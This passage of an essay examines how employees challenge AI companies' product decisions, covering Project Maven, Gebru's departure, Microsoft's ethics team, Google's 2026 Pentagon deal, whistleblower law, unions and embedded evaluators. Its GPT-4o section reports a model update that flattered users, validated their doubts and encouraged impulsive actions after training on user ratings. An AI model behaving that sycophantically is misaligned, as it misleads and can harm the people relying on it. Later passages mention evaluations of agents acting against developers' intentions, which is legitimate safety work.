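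Executives should have to answer questions whether or not a team holds a workshop. Otherwise, a product manager who wanted to avoid the questions would decline the workshop. The workshop discussion should also stay out of the record, because people may stop thinking aloud if everything they say could reach an executive. Afterward, individuals could decide which questions to send, without needing the team's agreement.

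The freedom to dissent without penalty is the hardest to secure. Of nearly 90,000 complaints that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received in 2015, 45% included a charge of retaliation, according to Dobbin and Kalev. These were allegations by people who took their complaints to a federal agency, so the figure doesn't show how often retaliation follows an ordinary complaint. Dobbin and Kalev also write that employees stop using a complaints procedure that doesn't work, and that managers then take the lack of complaints as good news. One human resources executive, for example, was pleased that her company had gone almost four years without a discrimination complaint.

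Asking questions anonymously would help protect practitioners in a large department. In a team of eight, everyone would know which practitioner had asked about a mood feature. That person's manager could wait six months and then give them a poor performance review, citing some other reason.

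## Company cases in which product direction was challenged

Most employee objections to a product go no further than a manager. In the few cases that have become public, outsiders can compare what employees asked for with what the company signed, launched or withdrew.

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Department of Defense use AI to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. Most employees found out in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June the company announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year. Within a week it published AI principles promising not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that broke international norms.

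The signatories' main argument was moral, but they also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire. This warning seems to have influenced Google. Gizmodo reported that Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Greene had said the contract was worth $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that Google hoped for much more later. The protest made this small contract damaging to Google, but nobody knows whether it would have been enough to stop a larger one.

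Google withdrew from a competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later that year. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, attributes the withdrawal to Google's AI principles. At the time, Google cited both the principles and its lack of some government certifications the work required.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google kept its pledge for about six years and eight months, then removed it from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and justified the change by arguing that Google has to work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. According to Turner, the company now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He doesn't consider this a principle, because it only commits Google to deciding later and so can't be broken.

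Critics inside Google could cite the pledge while it lasted. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations because, they said, the contracts violated its own rules. Research by Mayer and colleagues suggests that moral arguments work best when they fit an organisation's stated values. The letter's argument closely fit Google's, but it did not end the contracts, and management rewrote the values a few months later.

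### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI research team, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on whether language models could be too big. The paper discussed the energy used in training, the prejudice in text taken from the internet, and the risk that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Google already used language models in its search engine and was building larger ones, so the paper questioned a direction the company had chosen.

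Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if the company would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also criticised Google's record on diversity in an email to an internal mailing list. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, while Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

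Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had no authority over products. Any leverage she had came from her reputation. After her departure in December 2020, nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that her departure had led some people to question their place at the company, and in February 2021 Google changed how it handles sensitive departures. That month it also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the disputed paper Gebru had co-written on the risks of large language models, came out in March, and Google continued to build larger models.

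Gebru's case is closer to suppression than to co-optation, since she never stopped disagreeing. It is also poor evidence about the effect of presenting ethical concerns as product value. She had not argued that a smaller model would sell better, and the dispute over her email and the review deadline makes it impossible to say what a different argument would have achieved.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

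Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. In 2022 its members wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from text and could imitate a living artist's style from little more than the artist's name. They worried about artists' livelihoods and also made a business case, warning that bad publicity could damage Microsoft's brand. They suggested blocking the names of living artists.

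The technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023, citing employees, that Microsoft had released the tool in test markets without adopting this suggestion. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both statements could be true if the company chose a weaker fix.

Platformer reported that Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, that the company cut it to seven in October 2022, and that it later laid off the rest during a round of 10,000 job losses. At a meeting that October, a vice-president said senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. When someone asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same.

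Microsoft defended itself by saying that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in product teams. This may be a reasonable way to organise the work, but staff in product teams report to the people whose plans they might question, and the company lost a group that was somewhat independent of those people.

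The memo was a request for changes to how the tool worked, so the case offers little evidence about challenges to a product's purpose. It does give reason to doubt that a business argument will protect an ethics team. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed staff who used such arguments partly to give their employers a reason to keep them, and some of those staff also lost their jobs.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

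In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after giving good product metrics more weight than its own testers' doubt about the new version's quality. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

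OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. Before a launch, experienced staff talk to the new model to get a feel for how it behaves, which they call "vibe checks". Some of them said this one felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Executives decided to launch on the basis of these results, despite the testers' concerns.

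The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI launched the model partly because of users' reactions in the A/B test, but their approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped make the model more agreeable. A model trained partly to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether they like it, so the testers were the more independent check.

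OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase for early user feedback. If the company has kept these promises, its testers' concerns can stop a release without quantitative evidence, a power most ethics staff lack. A list of launches delayed by such concerns would help outsiders judge whether it has.

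None of this reopened the question of what ChatGPT is for. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use it for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, and that this use would now become a bigger part of its safety work. Someone might have asked whether a company should offer a confidant to hundreds of millions of people at all, but many customers would have said yes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, so many complained that it brought the old one back for paying users within days.

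### Google's Pentagon contract in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon in April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) notes that Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI said it kept full discretion over its own.

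Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent this. He assumed that Google's executives had learned to withstand petitions and sit-ins, and that they would not much mind losing 100 ordinary engineers but might mind losing ten people, or even one, whom they couldn't replace. He settled on Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

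Turner posted criticism of the expected deal in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He then wrote to them privately and collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, along with more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI, as Nolan reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

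Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal for a review body that would advise Dean and Pichai on military and surveillance contracts. The cloud business would have two of the seven seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have to disclose this. This is a version of the duty to respond, applied to contracts. Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate the proposal. They sent Turner to their own staff, who liked the proposal but told him he would hear nothing for months. Google signed before he heard back.

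Nearly 600 employees signed another letter to Pichai as news of the deal leaked. They argued on both business and moral grounds, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. One DeepMind researcher's count later put the number of signatures at about 1,000, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had roughly 85,000 employees at the time of the Maven letter and has about 190,000 now, so the share who signed fell from about 5% to about 0.5%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google had not told staff about the negotiations and many didn't know about the letter.

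Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A spokeswoman said in April that the company still opposed using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Google's contract with the Pentagon includes wording to that effect, but lawyers who have studied it think the wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google could also point out that several competitors had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic had suffered serious consequences for refusing.

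Turner left, and Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported the resignation of a Google director in June. Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. In a statement to the BBC, relayed in Chinese by 王 (2026) in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts by a consistent process, gives staff safe channels for raising concerns and has strict policies against retaliation.

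Liguori's experience of those channels was mixed. She worked on using AI to save energy in electricity grids, in a team that looks for socially useful applications. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori asked to discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel at a team meeting and that a senior manager refused. When she shared news articles internally, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language. She came to describe her own work as "building the nice face of the devil". She thought it gave Google the kind of legitimacy that critics of corporate ethics describe, though the project may still have saved energy.

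Google's only visible concession concerns speech. DeepMind's UK employment contracts barred staff for life from disparaging the company, and Liguori broke that clause by talking to reporters. In November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving. This makes it easier to object to the contract, which remains in force.

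Staff had less leverage than in 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened everyone's position, and that after Maven the company had closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that people had used to organise. Maven was also a separate project that a team could decline to work on, whereas the Pentagon bought access to Gemini, the same model that everyone else uses. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading images has no planning meeting in which to object to a military use, because the company agrees to that use in the sales contract. One researcher said, "Suddenly, the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very ...".

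OpenAI's staff protested against a similar deal, and customers joined in by boycotting ChatGPT. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, but the deal remained in place.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who objected, and how | Grounds | Leverage | What changed, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
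| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 employees, by open letter; some resigned | Moral, with a warning about the brand | Bad publicity over a small contract | Google left the project; its weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| Gebru, 2020 | A research leader, in a paper | Moral and technical | Her reputation and a staff protest | New rules on departures, none on models |
| Microsoft, 2022–23 | An ethics team, by memo | Harm to artists and to the brand | None over the launch | Microsoft and staff disagree about the tool; the team closed |
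| GPT-4o, 2025 | Expert testers, in pre-launch checks | Quality | None before launch | A rollback within days and a promise to let such concerns block launches |
| Pentagon contract, 2026 | Hundreds of Google employees, by letter, proposal and resignation | Moral, with business reasons | Scarce skills | The contract stands; Google stopped enforcing a gag on former UK staff |

Only the Maven protesters got a company to abandon something it wanted to do, and they did so by making it more damaging for the company to continue. Critics of product-value framing predict this pattern. But protesters in both 2018 and 2026 combined moral and business arguments and got opposite results, so the mix of arguments can't explain the difference. The size of the deal, the threat from the government and the state of the job market could each explain it.

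The sample is also skewed toward quiet arguments that failed, because reporters usually hear about a dispute after someone has given up on internal channels. When a quiet argument works, the company doesn't sign the contract or build the feature, and nobody writes a letter about it. Turner mentions a possible example. Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract this year, apparently after an ethics review, and he takes this as a sign that the review can sometimes stop a project. If he is right, people inside the company used argument to stop lawful and potentially lucrative work, which is the kind of case that defenders of internal ethics work need. He adds that the review can do this only when the military use is obvious in advance, as it is for a drone but not for a general-purpose model.

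Hindsight distorts the GPT-4o case in a similar way. The testers were right about that update, but if they also felt uneasy about a dozen others that caused no trouble, the decision to overrule them was less careless than it now looks.

Motives are even harder to establish. Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge but acknowledged that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal. Turner also infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to resign over it. Turner may be right, but Dean could have made the threat and still failed to get stronger terms.

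### Whistleblower law

An employee who can't rely on leverage might turn to whistleblower law. Its protection depends on what an objection is about, and doesn't require the employee to show that the objection is good for the product. In 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, when many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

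California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, partly addresses that complaint. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", whether or not the company has broken a law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

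SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of a few listed kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law would not have helped anyone who objected to the Pentagon contract itself. Its whistleblower protection also covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of SB 53, including a company's failure to follow its published safety framework, but that framework also concerns catastrophic risk. Other workers in California have to rely on an older law that protects reports of suspected illegality.

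The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers far more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. They must have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in a listed area, such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy. Since 2 August 2026, the protection has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive's definition of a breach includes technically lawful acts that defeat the purpose of the rules, which slightly widens what an objector can report.

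The AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidance treats the way a person types as biometric data. If the messaging company in the invented example sold a version of its mood feature to employers to monitor staff, the engineer could report it and the directive would protect her. If the company offered the feature only to its ordinary users and followed the rules, her belief that nobody should build it would not protect her under either law.

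### Works councils and unions

In much of Europe, employees elect works councils that have legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes consent. Germany's are among the strongest. A German employer needs its works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. A council could therefore block the company from using the mood feature on its own employees, but it has no such veto over what the company sells to others.

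Section 92a of Germany's Works Constitution Act, a less famous provision, comes closer. It lets a works council propose ways to safeguard employment, including changes to what the company produces and invests in. The employer must discuss the proposal and give reasons for rejecting it, in writing if the workplace has more than 100 employees. This is almost a duty to respond to a challenge to product direction. But the proposal has to be about protecting jobs, so a council that wanted to cancel a product on moral grounds would need to argue that another product would employ people more securely. The German subsidiary of an American company may also have little to do with the decision.

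Unions face a similar limit. Staff at DeepMind in London began a campaign for recognition in May 2026, largely over military contracts. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), they want a right to refuse, for ethical reasons, certain projects such as technology that would let a military automate killing. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had declined voluntary recognition for bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday" but would enter talks through a public mediation body.

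After those talks went badly, two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites WIRED. A union official accused management of treating the talks as box-ticking. Google DeepMind said that it had listened to staff on both sides and acted in good faith throughout. Reports of how many employees would be covered range from 1,000 to 1,200.

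The company also maintains that staff can bargain only over pay, hours and holiday, not over which contracts and technologies they work on. British law broadly sets this limit when the committee imposes union recognition, though an employer can agree to bargain about more. The organisers' demand for a right to refuse work is a clever way around the limit, because such a right is a condition of employment as well as a moral claim.

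A right to refuse work on grounds of conscience would let an employee follow her conscience and keep her job. The company could still give the work to someone else, unless so many people refused that nobody suitable remained. DeepMind's researchers might be able to stop a product this way because they are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing them. Engineers on ordinary product teams are in a weaker position, and only 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

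### Outside assessors

AI companies have recently begun to admit outsiders who don't depend on a product manager's goodwill. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto publication. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations also publish independently, within a scope agreed in advance, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

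These assessors are far more independent than ethics staff. They can report an unwelcome finding without arguing that it will please customers, and the company can't give them a poor performance review. But they examine a narrower range of issues than ethics staff do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups test areas such as deception, hacking and planning biology lab work.

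These assessments all concern severe risk or a model's behaviour. An assessor with a suitable agreement might well have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, but none of these assessors is responsible for deciding whether a lawful, well-behaved product should exist. Similarly, a bank examiner checks whether a bank's loans are sound and legal, but leaves the bank to decide whether to lend to casinos.

Assessors could still help with such objections without ruling on them. If a company adopted a duty to respond, an embedded assessor could keep the record of executives' answers. An assessor who can publish without the company's permission would be harder to pressure than an employee.
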